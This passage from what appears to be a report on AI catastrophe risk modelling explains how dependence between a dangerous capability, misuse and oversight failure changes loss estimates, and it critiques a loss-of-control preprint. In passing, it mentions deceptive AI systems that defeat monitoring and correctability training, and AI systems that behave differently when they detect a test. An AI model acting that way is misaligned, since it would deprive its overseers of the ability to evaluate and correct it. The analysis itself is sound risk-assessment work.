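Formulas for the total loss are often impossible to solve once a model includes several distributions. Analysts then use Monte Carlo simulation, which generates thousands of random cases and counts the results. For the office's table, a computer would do the following:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. C is present if the number is below 0.30.
2. Draw another number for M. The cutoff is 0.20 if C is present and 0.057 if it isn't.
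3. Draw a third number for O. The cutoff is 0.50 with both C and M, 0.30 with C alone, 0.20 with M alone and 0.136 with neither.
4. Record the combination and its loss.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times, then work out how often each loss occurred.

If the three draws are 0.12, 0.41 and 0.27, C is present, M is absent and O is present. M is absent because the second draw is above 0.20, the threshold for an attempt. O is present because the third draw is below 0.30, the threshold when only C is present.

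For a copula, the computer draws correlated values from bell curves, converts each to a percentile and looks up the quantity at that percentile in its own distribution. To get a correlation of 0.5, it can draw two independent values, A and B, and use A for the first quantity and 0.5 × A + 0.87 × B for the second. If A is 1.5 and B is 0.4, the quantities are at their 93rd and 86th percentiles. If the first is the number of attempts and the second is the hours before anyone stops them, this draw represents a case with unusually many attempts and an unusually slow response.

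The number of runs limits how precisely the simulation can estimate the probability of a rare event. For an event with probability p, the standard error after N runs is √[p × (1 − p) / N]. After 10,000 runs, an estimate of 3% has a 95% range of about 2.7% to 3.3%. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of p takes roughly 100/p runs, which is about 3,300 for a probability of 3% and a million for 0.01%. More runs reduce only this random error and do not correct errors in the experts' judgments.

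Jackson and colleagues list simulation as an alternative to Bayesian networks and say that it typically requires historical data. Murray and colleagues combined the two methods by running simulations on their Bayesian networks using experts' ranges. The office can calculate the probabilities of its eight combinations exactly, so it doesn't need simulation for them. It would need simulation to let each loss vary or to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result.

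### Matching the model to the data

The right model depends on what the assessor knows about the links between factors and how many questions experts can answer well. The last column gives the number of inputs for ten factors or components.

| What the assessor has | Suitable model | Inputs for ten |
|---|---|---|
| A few yes-or-no factors and experts who can judge each combination | Complete table | 1,023 probabilities |
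| More factors, with a good account of which ones affect which | Bayesian network | At most 35 probabilities, with up to two parents each |
| Similar safeguards and some records of shared failures | Beta-factor model | 2, if the safeguards are identical |
| Many factors that depend mainly on one condition | One-factor threshold model | 10 probabilities and ρ |
| Quantities such as losses or hours, with a distribution for each | Copula | 10 distributions and 45 correlations |

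Assessors can combine these models. For example, a Bayesian network might link C, M and O, while a beta-factor model gives the chance that several monitors fail together and a copula links the number of victims to the economic damage. The office has only three factors, so it keeps the complete table and attaches its losses to that.

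## How assuming independence distorts the loss distribution

The office can now calculate its loss distribution either by multiplying the marginal probabilities of 30% for a dangerous capability (C), 10% for a misuse attempt (M) and 20% for an oversight failure (O), or by using the joint probabilities that follow from its experts' conditional estimates. The marginals and the loss in each scenario are the same in both calculations, so any difference in the results comes from dependence.

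### The example calculated both ways

All the figures are invented and cover five years, with losses in billions of dollars. The last column shows how much each row adds to the expected loss when the office replaces the assumption of independence with the experts' estimates.

| Factors present | Loss | Probability if independent | Probability with dependence | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
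| C, M and O | 1,000 | 0.6% | 3.0% | +24.0 |
| C and O | 100 | 5.4% | 7.2% | +1.8 |
| C and M | 20 | 2.4% | 3.0% | +0.12 |
| M and O | 10 | 1.4% | 0.8% | −0.06 |
| O only | 2 | 12.6% | 9.0% | −0.07 |
| M only | 1 | 5.6% | 3.2% | −0.02 |
| C only | 0 | 21.6% | 16.8% | 0 |
| None | 0 | 50.4% | 57.0% | 0 |

The chance of all three factors occurring together is five times what it would be under independence. A misuse attempt (M) is twice as likely as usual when a dangerous capability (C) is present (20% instead of 10%), and an oversight failure (O) is two and a half times as likely as usual when both are present (50% instead of 20%). Each increase is modest, but multiplying them gives the fivefold rise. The correlations seem even more modest, at 0.22 between C and M, 0.23 between C and O, and 0.15 between M and O.

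| Result | If independent | With dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one factor | 49.6% | 43.0% |
| Chance of losing $100 billion or more | 6.0% | 10.2% |
| Expected loss | $12.3 billion | $38.1 billion |
| 95% value at risk | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 95% expected shortfall | $208 billion | $640 billion |
| 99% value at risk | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 99% expected shortfall | $640 billion | $1,000 billion |

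The expected loss triples when dependence is included, and 93% of the increase comes from the first row of the loss table, where all three factors occur together. Assuming independence also distorts how important each danger looks. If the factors are independent, C and O without a misuse attempt account for 44% of the expected loss, and all three together account for 49%. With dependence, the shares are 19% and 79%. An office that assumed independence would therefore put too little of its budget into preventing deliberate attacks.

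Assuming independence might also lead a decision-maker to reject a programme worth paying for. Suppose that $10 billion of better monitoring would prevent half of the oversight failures that occur when C and M are both present. Preventing a failure reduces the loss from $1,000 billion to $20 billion. Under independence, the programme prevents a failure in 0.3% of periods and saves $2.9 billion on average, much less than it costs. With dependence, it prevents a failure in 1.5% of periods and saves $14.7 billion on average.

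### Why one measure does not change

The 95% value at risk is $100 billion in both cases because it measures only the loss at which the worst 5% of cases begins. Under independence, the worst 0.6% of cases cost $1,000 billion and the next 5.4% cost $100 billion. With dependence, those shares are 3% and 7.2%, so the 5% mark falls among the $100 billion losses either way. The value at risk would change only if the chance of all three factors occurring together rose above 5%.

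Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. Under independence, those outcomes consist of a 0.6% chance of a $1,000 billion loss and a 4.4% chance of a $100 billion loss, so expected shortfall is $208 billion. With dependence, the chances are 3% and 2%, and expected shortfall rises to $640 billion.

The tenfold jump in the 99% value at risk is partly a result of the office's choice of the 99% level. The measure equals $100 billion if the chance of all three factors is 1% or less, and $1,000 billion if it is higher. A revision from 0.9% to 1.1% would therefore produce the same jump as the change from 0.6% to 3%. At the 99.9% level, both versions of the example give $1,000 billion, so the measure again shows no effect of dependence.

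With dependence, every case in the worst 1% already costs $1,000 billion, the largest loss in the table, so the 99% expected shortfall would not rise even if the chance of all three factors doubled. This is because the office gave each combination of factors a single loss. If half of the cases with all three factors instead cost $200 billion and half cost $1,800 billion, their average would still be $1,000 billion. The 99% expected shortfall would stay at $640 billion under independence but rise to $1,800 billion with dependence. An assessor who uses one typical loss for each combination may therefore understate how much dependence matters.

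### When independence overstates the risk

The chance that at least one factor occurs is lower with dependence, at 43.0% instead of 49.6%. The average number of factors per period is 0.6 either way, because it is the sum of the three marginal probabilities, so if the factors tend to occur in the same periods, more periods have none. Suppose the office had to spend $10 billion on an emergency response in any period with at least one factor, however many occurred. Assuming independence would give an expected cost of $4.96 billion per period, when the correct figure is $4.30 billion.

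Whether assuming independence overstates or understates the expected loss depends on how losses combine. In the table below, each of two events has a 10% chance of occurring and costs $100 billion if it occurs alone. If they are independent, both occur in 1% of cases and exactly one occurs in 18%. If they are completely dependent, both occur in 10% of cases and neither occurs alone.

| Loss if both events occur | Expected loss if independent | Expected loss if they always coincide |
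|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, because both destroy the same thing | $19 billion | $10 billion |
| $200 billion, because the losses add up | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| $1,000 billion, because each makes the other worse | $28 billion | $100 billion |

Assuming independence overstates the expected loss in the first row, gets it right in the second and understates it in the third. The office's test resembles the third row, since C causes no loss on its own but multiplies the loss from an oversight failure by 50.

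The two cases in the second row still differ in the tail. When the losses add up, the worst 5% of cases average $120 billion if the events are independent and $200 billion if they always coincide. An insurer with many such policies that assumed independence would charge the right average premium, but might not have enough money in a bad year.

Value at risk can even fall as dependence rises. Suppose each of the two events has a 4% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and the losses add up. If the events are independent, at least one occurs in 7.8% of cases, so the 95% value at risk is $100 billion. If they always coincide, neither occurs in 96% of cases, so the 95% value at risk is zero. Judged by value at risk alone, the second situation looks safer, but it is more dangerous because its 95% expected shortfall is $160 billion, compared with $103 billion under independence.

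### Negative dependence

In some cases from 2026, developers responded to a dangerous capability with stronger safeguards. If such responses reduce the chance of an oversight failure to 10% when C is present, the chance when C is absent has to be 24.3% to keep the marginal probability of O at 20%. If M is independent of both, the probability of all three factors falls to 0.3%, half the figure under independence, and the expected loss falls from $12.3 billion to $6.8 billion. The chance of at least one factor rises to 52.3%, because C and O are now less likely to occur in the same period. Assuming independence when the dependence is negative therefore overstates the worst losses and understates how often something goes wrong.

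Positive and negative links between factors can cancel. If a dangerous capability doubles the chance of a misuse attempt to 20%, as the office's experts believe, but halves the chance of an oversight failure to 10%, all three factors occur together in 30% × 20% × 10%, or 0.6%, of periods, the same as under independence. The expected loss still changes, to $9.9 billion, because a dangerous capability and an oversight failure occur together without a misuse attempt much less often. So an assessor can't conclude that the factors are independent just because the independent estimate for all three is correct.

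### When the size of the loss depends on the same cause

The probability, severity and reach of a harmful action can increase together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated this in a model of AI agents that handle a company's customer operations. They ran 500,000 episodes, each with 12 steps at which an agent could do harm, and assumed that something adversarial, such as an attack, triggered 3% of them.

The trigger raised the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, raised the unrecoverable share of a loss from 15% to 75%, and made the harm reach two and a half times as far. For ordinary losses, these changes together multiply the expected damage at each step by about 560 (45 × 5 × 2.5). The trigger also made large irreversible transfers of money 20 times as likely.

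Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach gave an expected loss of $838 per episode. The correct average was $1,775, 2.1 times as much. Episodes with a trigger were only 3% of the total but made up 98% of the worst 1%, so about a third of triggered episodes were among the worst 1%.

Nagaraj and Lee chose illustrative parameters, so these results aren't evidence about real AI agents, and a different trigger could produce a much larger or smaller gap than 2.1. The simulation does show how the gap arises. Each of the three averages includes the bad episodes, but multiplying the averages treats a severe loss as equally likely to follow a trigger or an ordinary mistake.

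The choice of tail measure mattered more than the error in the average. The 99% value at risk was about $17,000, and the 99% expected shortfall was about $166,000. With more human review and more reversible actions, the value at risk fell below an assumed limit of $2,500, so a company that set its limit by that measure would have approved the agents. The expected shortfall stayed above the limit at every level tested. Review made the irreversible transfers rarer, but each one still cost about $80,000.

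Dependence between episodes affects how many have a trigger at the same time, but not the chance of a trigger in any one episode. The simulation links episodes through a shared factor, with a correlation of 0.55 between the hidden scores that determine whether a trigger occurs. Raising this correlation to 0.80 left the chance of a trigger in each episode at 3%, so, as expected, it broke none of the limits that Nagaraj and Lee had set for a single episode.

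The distortion appears when an assessor adds up losses across agents. For recoverable financial losses, one agent needed $2,245 of protection at the 99% level. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, this fell to $153 per agent because good results for some offset bad results for others. In a fleet of 256 agents built on one AI model, it was $782 per agent, about five times as much. An assessor who tests single episodes can therefore get every individual result right and still underestimate the loss for a company that runs hundreds of agents.

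### The same correlation with different extremes

Replacing the independence assumption with a table of correlations can still leave the probability of the largest losses almost undetermined. In the office's example, the three marginal probabilities and three correlations are consistent with any chance of all three factors from 0% to 3.8%, so the expected loss can be anywhere from $11.9 billion to $45.1 billion. The lower figure is slightly below the expected loss under independence, even though every pair of factors is positively correlated. The office avoids this problem because its experts estimated the chance of O when C and M are both present.

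A similar problem arises with quantities such as damage or response times. Siburg (2026), in *Dependence measures as spectral risk measures*, compared two models of a very large loan portfolio in which each borrower's chance of default depends on a shared economic factor. One model uses a Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence, and the other uses a t copula, which has it. The models have almost equal correlation parameters, 0.447 and 0.441, and the same score on a general measure of dependence that is zero for independent quantities and one if the first determines the second.

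The table gives results for loans that each have a 1% chance of default.

| Share of the portfolio lost | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1% | 1% |
| 99.9% value at risk | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| Average in the worst 0.1% of cases | 18% | 52% |

A bank that chose the first model would prepare for about a third of the extreme losses in the second. The error would be larger for investors who bear only the losses above a threshold. With the t copula, their expected loss is about 30 times as high if the threshold is 15% of the portfolio, and several hundred times as high if it is 30%.

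Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, did a similar experiment with simulated frost in three regions. The correlation between the regions' temperatures stayed close to 0.3 while tail dependence rose from zero to 0.29. The chance that all three regions had one of their coldest 5% of seasons at the same time rose from 0.17% to 0.73%. If the regions were independent, that chance would be 0.0125%. Including the correlation therefore corrected part of the error, but the result could still be too low by a factor of four.

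Both comparisons come from finance and insurance, and neither establishes how much tail dependence there is between AI risks. They do show that extreme losses can be large even when correlation is modest. De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026) prove in *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* that small departures from a Gaussian model can, in principle, raise the worst-case value at risk to the full amount a lender has at stake.

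Historical records are unlikely to show which model is right. In Siburg's simulations, measures that focused on moderately bad outcomes usually distinguished the two copulas with about 1,700 observations and almost always with 8,000. General measures of dependence couldn't identify the one with the heavier tail even with 125,000. Examining the worst 0.1% directly with the same method would require about a billion observations. AI incident databases contain far fewer entries, many of them irrelevant to mass harm, so an assessor has to rely on experts' judgement of the extremes.

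### Two safeguards with one unknown failure rate

Independence can also be wrong when no single event disables both safeguards. Suppose a developer uses two monitors of the same type. Both have the same unknown failure rate, which is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and they fail independently given that rate. Each monitor therefore has a 10% chance of failing, and an analyst who assumes independence multiplies the two chances to get a 1% chance that both fail.

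The correct calculation treats the two possibilities separately. If the rate is 1%, both fail in 0.01% of cases. If it is 19%, both fail in 3.61%. The average is 1.81%, nearly twice the analyst's figure. In general, for two safeguards that share an unknown failure rate,

P(both fail) = (average rate)² + variance of the rate

The variance measures how uncertain the analyst is about the rate. Here it is 0.0081, and adding it to 0.01 gives 0.0181. The relative error grows with the number of safeguards. With three, multiplying gives 0.1%, but the correct figure is 0.34%. With four, it gives 0.01%, but the correct figure is 0.065%, more than six times as high.

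Apostolakis and Kaplan identified this error in nuclear risk studies in their 1981 paper *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*. It is easy to miss when the analyst has checked that the safeguards have separate power supplies, staff and software. The failures are still dependent in the analyst's estimate because the analyst is uncertain about the failure rate the monitors share. If one monitor fails, that is evidence that the rate is probably 19%, so the estimated chance that the other fails rises from 10% to 18.1%.

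A simulation makes the same mistake if it draws a separate failure rate for each monitor, as in the earlier example of a ten-step attack. The analyst should draw one rate per run and use it for both monitors.

Testing can reduce this kind of dependence much faster than it reduces a physical common cause. Suppose one monitor passes 20 out of 20 realistic tests. This result is about 55 times as likely if its failure rate is 1% as if it is 19%. The chance that both monitors fail falls from 1.81% to about 0.07%, even though nobody has tested the second one. The calculation depends on the two monitors having the same failure rate and on the tests resembling real attacks. Realistic tests are hard to ensure for AI systems that behave differently when they detect a test.

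### Averaging experts too early

Averaging experts' marginal probabilities before multiplying them produces the same error, and the error is larger with three factors than in the earlier example with two. Suppose one expert gives each of C, M and O a 50% chance, another gives each a 10% chance, and both consider the factors independent. Averaging the marginals first gives a joint probability of 2.7%, while averaging the two experts' joint probabilities, 12.5% and 0.1%, gives 6.3%.

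With the office's losses, the expected loss is $35.6 billion if the analyst averages the two experts' marginals first and $72.0 billion if they average the experts' joint probabilities. The second figure is right if the analyst thinks the two experts are equally likely to be correct.

Averaging the joint probabilities makes the result depend almost entirely on the first expert, who supplies more than 99% of the 6.3%. If that expert is more pessimistic than the evidence justifies, the combined estimate will be much too high, so the analyst should show both experts' joint probabilities next to the average. Averaging the marginals first would make the result look less dependent on one person, but only because it ignores the fact that the same person gave all three high answers.

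### A narrow interval for loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026 gives a 12.8% probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is surprisingly narrow for an unprecedented event several decades away, and the preprint cites a survey with answers from 10% to 80% for superintelligent systems.

The analysts used a bowtie diagram, which puts the feared event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Each path has safeguards, called barriers. The diagram includes six threats, among them deceptive AI systems, power-seeking and malicious misuse. The analysts multiplied each threat's probability by the chance that every barrier on its path fails. For deceptive AI, the most likely values are a 20% chance of the threat and failure chances of 60%, 50% and 45% for the three barriers, which give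 2.7%. They then added the results for the six paths to get the total probability.

Each input had a lowest, most likely and highest value to represent uncertainty. In each of 1,000 runs, a computer drew a value for each input independently of the others. With 23 inputs, a high value for one usually occurs alongside low values for others, so the total seldom moves far from its centre. Independent draws from the published ranges therefore produce an interval of about 11% to 15%.

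Errors in the inputs are unlikely to be independent. The analysts took many of the values from the same few reports and often inferred a number where the source gave none. If they were too optimistic about how well monitoring works, they were probably too optimistic about other safeguards. In the most extreme case, where every input is at the same percentile of its range in each run, the same ranges give a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, more than five times as wide as the published one.

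The preprint's own sensitivity analysis supports this. Moving all six threat probabilities to the bottom of their ranges together lowered the total to 8.2%, and moving them all to the top raised it to 17.9%. Both results lie well outside the published interval, even though the barriers stayed at their usual values.

Part of this dependence is visible in the diagram, where four of the barriers appear on more than one path. "Scalable alignment techniques", for example, appears on three paths with the same range, but the program drew a different value for each path. Drawing one value for each repeated barrier would correct the mistake that Apostolakis and Kaplan described, but it would widen the interval by only about a fifth. Errors shared across different inputs could have a much larger effect.

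Independent sampling therefore explains much, but not all, of the interval's narrowness. The analysts let each barrier's failure chance vary by only 10 percentage points in either direction, so even the widest interval these ranges allow stops at 23.5%, far below the top of the range in the survey the preprint cites.

The central estimate depends on a second assumption of independence. Even if the analysts knew every failure chance exactly, multiplying them would be correct only if the failure of one barrier didn't make the next more likely to fail. A deceptive AI system that defeats monitoring may well also defeat training meant to keep it correctable. Multiplying the most likely input values gives a total of 12.4% across the six paths. If failures on each path overlapped as much as possible, so that every barrier failed whenever the most reliable one did, the total would be 37.7%.

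The analysts made a smaller error in the opposite direction by adding the six paths as if no two could occur in the same future. If the paths were independent, the chance of at least one would be 11.8% instead of 12.4%, and lower still if they tended to occur together. The possible understatement from the barriers is much larger than this overstatement, so 12.8% is more likely too low than too high if the individual inputs are right. The analysts acknowledge that correlated failures could raise the risk, yet they describe the narrow interval as a sign of robustness.

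The loss figure has a separate problem. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if humans lose control, and concludes that measures taken afterwards would prevent most of the harm. But its formula has already multiplied each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the score also averages in futures in which humans keep control. The score therefore can't support the claim that losing control would usually do limited harm. Dividing out the 12.8% gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds six consequences that can occur together.

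## Checking, challenging and reporting the result

The office's expected loss of $38.1 billion, about three times the figure under independence, depends on ten people's judgement and on losses the office chose. Before publishing it, the office needs to know which inputs matter most, how wrong the figure could be, and whether another team would reach a similar answer. As before, all the office's figures are invented.

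### Moving the inputs

The simplest check is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one input and recalculates the result. The experts gave an oversight failure (O) a 50% chance when a dangerous capability (C) and a misuse attempt (M) are both present. The expected loss would be $26.4 billion if that chance were 30%, and $49.8 billion if it were 70%. The table shows the same calculation for other inputs, with the marginal probabilities of C, M and O held at 30%, 10% and 20% in every row.

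| Input | Estimate | Range tried | Expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O given C and M | 50% | 30% to 70% | 26.4 to 49.8 |
| M given C | 20% | 10% to 30% | 23.8 to 52.4 |
| O given C without M | 30% | 20% to 40% | 35.7 to 40.4 |
| O given M without C | 20% | 10% to 30% | 38.1 throughout |
| Loss when all three occur | $1,000 billion | $500 billion to $2,000 billion | 23.1 to 68.1 |

The office doesn't need to refine its estimate of O given M without C any further. If there is time for one more session with the experts, it should cover either the link between C and M or the size of the largest loss.

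Changing one input at a time misses errors that several inputs share. For example, the expected loss is $70.0 billion if the probability of M given C is 30% and the probability of O given C and M is 70%, but $17.9 billion if those probabilities are 10% and 30%.

The marginal probabilities also need checking. The experts' answers for C ranged from 5% to 70%. Raising C to 70% and changing nothing else would break the limits that the marginals set, so the office keeps the conditional probabilities fixed and lets the marginals of M and O change. The expected loss is then $6.7 billion if C has a 5% chance and $88.3 billion if it has a 70% chance. The gap between these losses matters more than anything in the table, even though it comes from the panel's two most extreme answers.

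A sensitivity analysis is most useful when it shows where a decision would change. The $10 billion monitoring programme in the earlier example pays for itself only if the probability of O given C and M is above 34%. The experts estimated 50%, but the range tested extends below 34%.

In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different people supply the numbers. Importance can be measured with the Shapley value, which divides a change in the result among its causes. Including the link between C and M and the links from both to O raises the office's expected loss by $25.8 billion. The link between C and M adds $5.8 billion if the office includes it first and $14.3 billion if it includes it last, so its Shapley value is the average, $10.1 billion. The same calculation gives $15.7 billion, or 61% of the total,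 for the links to O. If a new panel produced a similar split, the model would at least be internally consistent, though it could still be wrong.

### The widest possible range

If someone accepts the marginal probabilities but rejects everything the experts said about dependence, the office can still calculate the smallest and largest expected losses that the marginals allow. The expected loss is smallest if no two factors ever coincide, and largest if every misuse attempt coincides with both other factors and every remaining oversight failure coincides with a dangerous capability.

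| Factors present | Loss ($ billion) | Probability, smallest expected loss | Probability, largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, M and O | 1,000 | 0% | 10% |
| C and O | 100 | 0% | 10% |
| C and M | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| M and O | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| O only | 2 | 20% | 0% |
| M only | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| C only | 0 | 30% | 10% |
| None | 0 | 40% | 70% |
| Expected loss | | $0.5 billion | $110 billion |

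Both columns match the marginals, yet one expected loss is 220 times the other. Neither extreme is believable. In the first, a dangerous capability would have to prevent all misuse attempts and oversight failures. The bounds are still useful because they show how much of the result comes from the experts' answers about dependence. Once the office accepts that M has a 20% chance given C, the range narrows to $1.6–$74.0 billion. Accepting the estimates of how often each pair occurs together narrows it to $11.9–$45.1 billion, and the estimate of O given C and M fixes the expected loss at $38.1 billion.

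Bounds also help when scenarios overlap by an unknown amount. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which sets out a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives a rule for this. If an event that fits several scenarios costs only as much as the most expensive of them, the total expected loss is at least the largest single expected loss and at most the sum of all the expected losses. In the earlier example of a cyberattack on the power grid and a failure of critical infrastructure, the separate expected losses were $4 billion and $6 billion, so the total had to be between $6 billion and $10 billion. The correct figure was $8 billion.

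### Hidden dependence

Better information about dependence narrows the range for the expected loss, but it may not narrow the range for the most extreme losses. De Vecchi and colleagues attribute this to "hidden dependence", meaning that two models can match almost everywhere and differ only in a rare event where all the losses peak together.

Suppose ten factors each have a 10% chance of occurring. They are independent except in a crisis, which has a 0.1% chance of happening and causes all ten to occur. The correlation between any two factors is only about 0.009, too small to detect in a short record. But the chance that all ten occur together is about one in a thousand, compared with one in ten billion if they were always independent.

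De Vecchi and colleagues apply the idea to 500 equal loans, each with a 1% chance of default. Their reference model uses a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.1, and its 99.9% value at risk is 41 defaults. They consider every model at least as close to the reference model as one with a t copula and 20 degrees of freedom, which analysts would struggle to tell apart from the reference model using data. In one of these models, all 500 loans default together in about 0.15% of cases. Since 0.15% is more than 0.1%, its 99.9% value at risk is 500 defaults, about 12 times the reference value. An analyst who knew only the individual default probabilities would get the same worst case, so knowing the joint distribution almost exactly did not lower it.

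This result shows what is possible without showing that it is likely. De Vecchi and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find such extreme dependence unrealistic, but they argue that analysts without data on the tail should leave the possibility open. In the same model, the 99% expected shortfall was 3.6 times the reference figure, a serious but much smaller increase. Assessors of AI risk should therefore treat a 99.9% figure more cautiously than a 99% one, and either more cautiously than an expected loss.

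### Starting from an unacceptable loss

A reverse stress test starts with an unacceptable loss instead of an event, and looks for the most likely combination of events that would cause it.

Suppose the office decides that it can't accept a loss of $100 billion or more. Two combinations in its table would cause one: all three factors together, which has a 3% chance, and C and O without M, which has a 7.2% chance. If such a loss happened, there would therefore be a 71% chance that nobody had attempted misuse. With a limit of $1,000 billion, only all three factors together would cause an unacceptable loss. The office should try several limits, because the limit determines which danger the test identifies.

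The office can then look for whatever would make those factors occur together. In the earlier example of stolen model weights, a theft happened in only 10% of years but in 99% of the years when all three factors occurred. This result would give a developer good reason to protect the weights before buying another monitor.

*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) explains why scenarios chosen by hand can mislead. A useful scenario must be both severe and plausible, and people are poor at judging which combination of shocks would most plausibly produce a large loss. Suppose a loss is the sum of two independent quantities that each follow a standard bell curve, and a total of 6 would be a disaster. The total could reach 6 because one quantity is 6 and the other is at its average of 0, or because both are 3. The second combination is about 8,000 times as likely,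 so an assessor who tested only one enormous shock would miss the more likely way for the disaster to happen.

Deo proves that, under certain assumptions about the tails, the conditions behind a very large loss are nearly always close to the most likely combination that could cause it. His method stretches ordinary observations towards more extreme values while preserving those combinations. In experiments on two models of financial networks, it reproduced the pattern of extreme losses, including where rival methods generated no extreme cases. People assessing AI risk have few observations to stretch, so they can use Deo's reasoning more easily than his method.

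A reverse stress test can find only the routes its model contains, so the office should also ask people who didn't build the table how AI could cost the world $1,000 billion without C, M and O all occurring. A convincing answer would mean the table needs another row or a larger loss in an existing one.

### Comparing the result with events

Analysts normally validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, such as by checking a model of flood losses against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that the AI catastrophes these models describe have not occurred, and that records of near misses are poor. Sources also disagree widely about the damage from known incidents, and investigators often can't tell how much an AI system contributed. As attackers come to use AI routinely, analysts will also lose the record of attacks without AI that they need for comparison.

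Testing the office's estimate by waiting for outcomes would take far too long. The office gives a 97% chance that the next five years will pass without all three factors occurring, while an analyst who assumed independence would give 99.4%. If the three factors don't coincide, both estimates will seem right. It would take about 120 such periods in a row, or 600 years, for the evidence to favour the analyst's estimate by 20 to 1.

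Assessors can check parts of the model much sooner. Jackson and colleagues suggest using controlled trials, such as trials of how much an AI model helps novice hackers, and comparing the results with the experts' estimates before adding them to the model. An office could test its 50% estimate for O given C and M by staging attacks. Srivastava calculates that if a safeguard stops all of 29 staged attacks, its failure rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. That result would be strong evidence against 50%, provided the attacks were independent and resembled real ones. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 attacks without a failure, and below 0.1% would take 2,995.

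Small trials can also make a safeguard look better than the evidence supports. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, 12 of 40 failures lead to harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, so the safeguard appears to prevent 96% of the harm. A cautious assessor compares the highest plausible rate of harm with the safeguard to the lowest plausible rate without it, which reduces the estimate to 59%.

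Even good estimates go out of date. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption with its evidence and the assessor's confidence in it, then updating the risk model when something relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. If the risk model were reviewed only once a year, it could stay out of date for months.

### Comparing the result with a second team's model

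The experts at the workshop expected the field to need several risk models instead of one. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those with better track records, but no model of AI catastrophe has a track record. For now, assessors can compare these models but have no sound basis for weighting them.

A comparison is informative only if the teams work independently. The office's one-factor threshold model isn't an independent check, because the office fitted it to the complete table. A second team should recruit different experts and choose its own model, but the teams need to agree beforehand on the definitions, the time period and the loss scale.

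Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement about which safeguards work best may matter more for decisions than agreement about the expected loss. Suppose the office can afford only one of two equally priced programmes. The attack programme prevents half of the oversight failures that occur when C and M are both present. The system programme prevents half of those that occur when C is present without M. The table shows the expected saving from each programme under three of the earlier views of dependence. The last row assumes that developers respond to a dangerous capability with better oversight, and that misuse attempts are independent of both.

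| View of dependence | Attack programme ($ billion) | System programme ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' estimates | 14.70 | 3.60 |
| Independence | 2.94 | 2.70 |
| Better oversight when C is present | 1.47 | 1.35 |

The attack programme ranks first in every row, even though its estimated saving varies tenfold. Its lead is small in the last two rows, and a modest change in the losses could reverse the order. The ranking can't show whether either programme is worth buying. At a cost of $10 billion, only the attack programme is worthwhile, and only if the experts' estimates are roughly right.

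Workshop participants thought that an organisation shouldn't audit a model it had helped a developer build. Some suggested that developers should produce the basic risk models and that outside evaluators should challenge them with independent information. Several liked the idea of an international body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares models from many research groups. They also noted that governments with an interest in low estimates have put pressure on that panel, and AI companies would have similar reasons to do so.

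### Whether the probabilities are only guesses

The main objection to a joint-risk test is that its probabilities are guesses and the arithmetic makes them look like measurements. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely, which gives this objection some force. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people may not be estimating the same thing, since some mean human extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

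Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and AI pioneer, puts the chance at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't making a prediction and wanted only to convey that the danger was real and serious. He added that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

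Hinton is still confident that some estimates are too low. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he told the BBC that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. His car example also shows that a rough estimate can be enough to make a decision, because most people would refuse the ride whether the chance was 5% or 20%.

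A joint-risk test asks experts narrower questions than Hinton was answering, and they can check some of their answers against trials. But it combines many uncertain numbers, and the workshop participants warned that a more detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy. That warning applies to the office's figure of $38.1 billion, which its evidence cannot distinguish from $37 billion or $40 billion. A public summary should therefore say "about $40 billion" and give the range beside it.

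Ranges answer only part of the objection, because the ends of a range are also judgements. If the office reports $26 billion to $50 billion, it relies on someone's view that the probability of O given C and M is between 30% and 70%. The range from $0.5 billion to $110 billion avoids any judgement about dependence, but it still relies on the experts' marginal probabilities and the office's loss estimates. Rankings of safeguards are less sensitive to errors in these numbers, and for many decisions a ranking is all a government or company needs.

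The best reply is that an analyst who leaves out dependence is still guessing. Multiplying the marginals gives exactly 0.6% for all three factors occurring together, but the marginals allow anything from 0% to 10%. The analyst has chosen one point in that range, usually without evidence. Refusing to give any number has a similar problem. A government that rejects the $10 billion monitoring programme on cost grounds is acting as if the three factors had less than about a 2% chance of occurring together. Publishing an estimate lets other people challenge that belief.

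### Which figures to report

Srivastava proposes that assessors report a tail figure for extreme losses, such as value at risk or expected shortfall, only if they have a defensible loss distribution to calculate it from. Otherwise, they should report bounds and the losses in stated stress scenarios, which don't need probabilities. They should not use a low expected loss as a substitute for a stress scenario.

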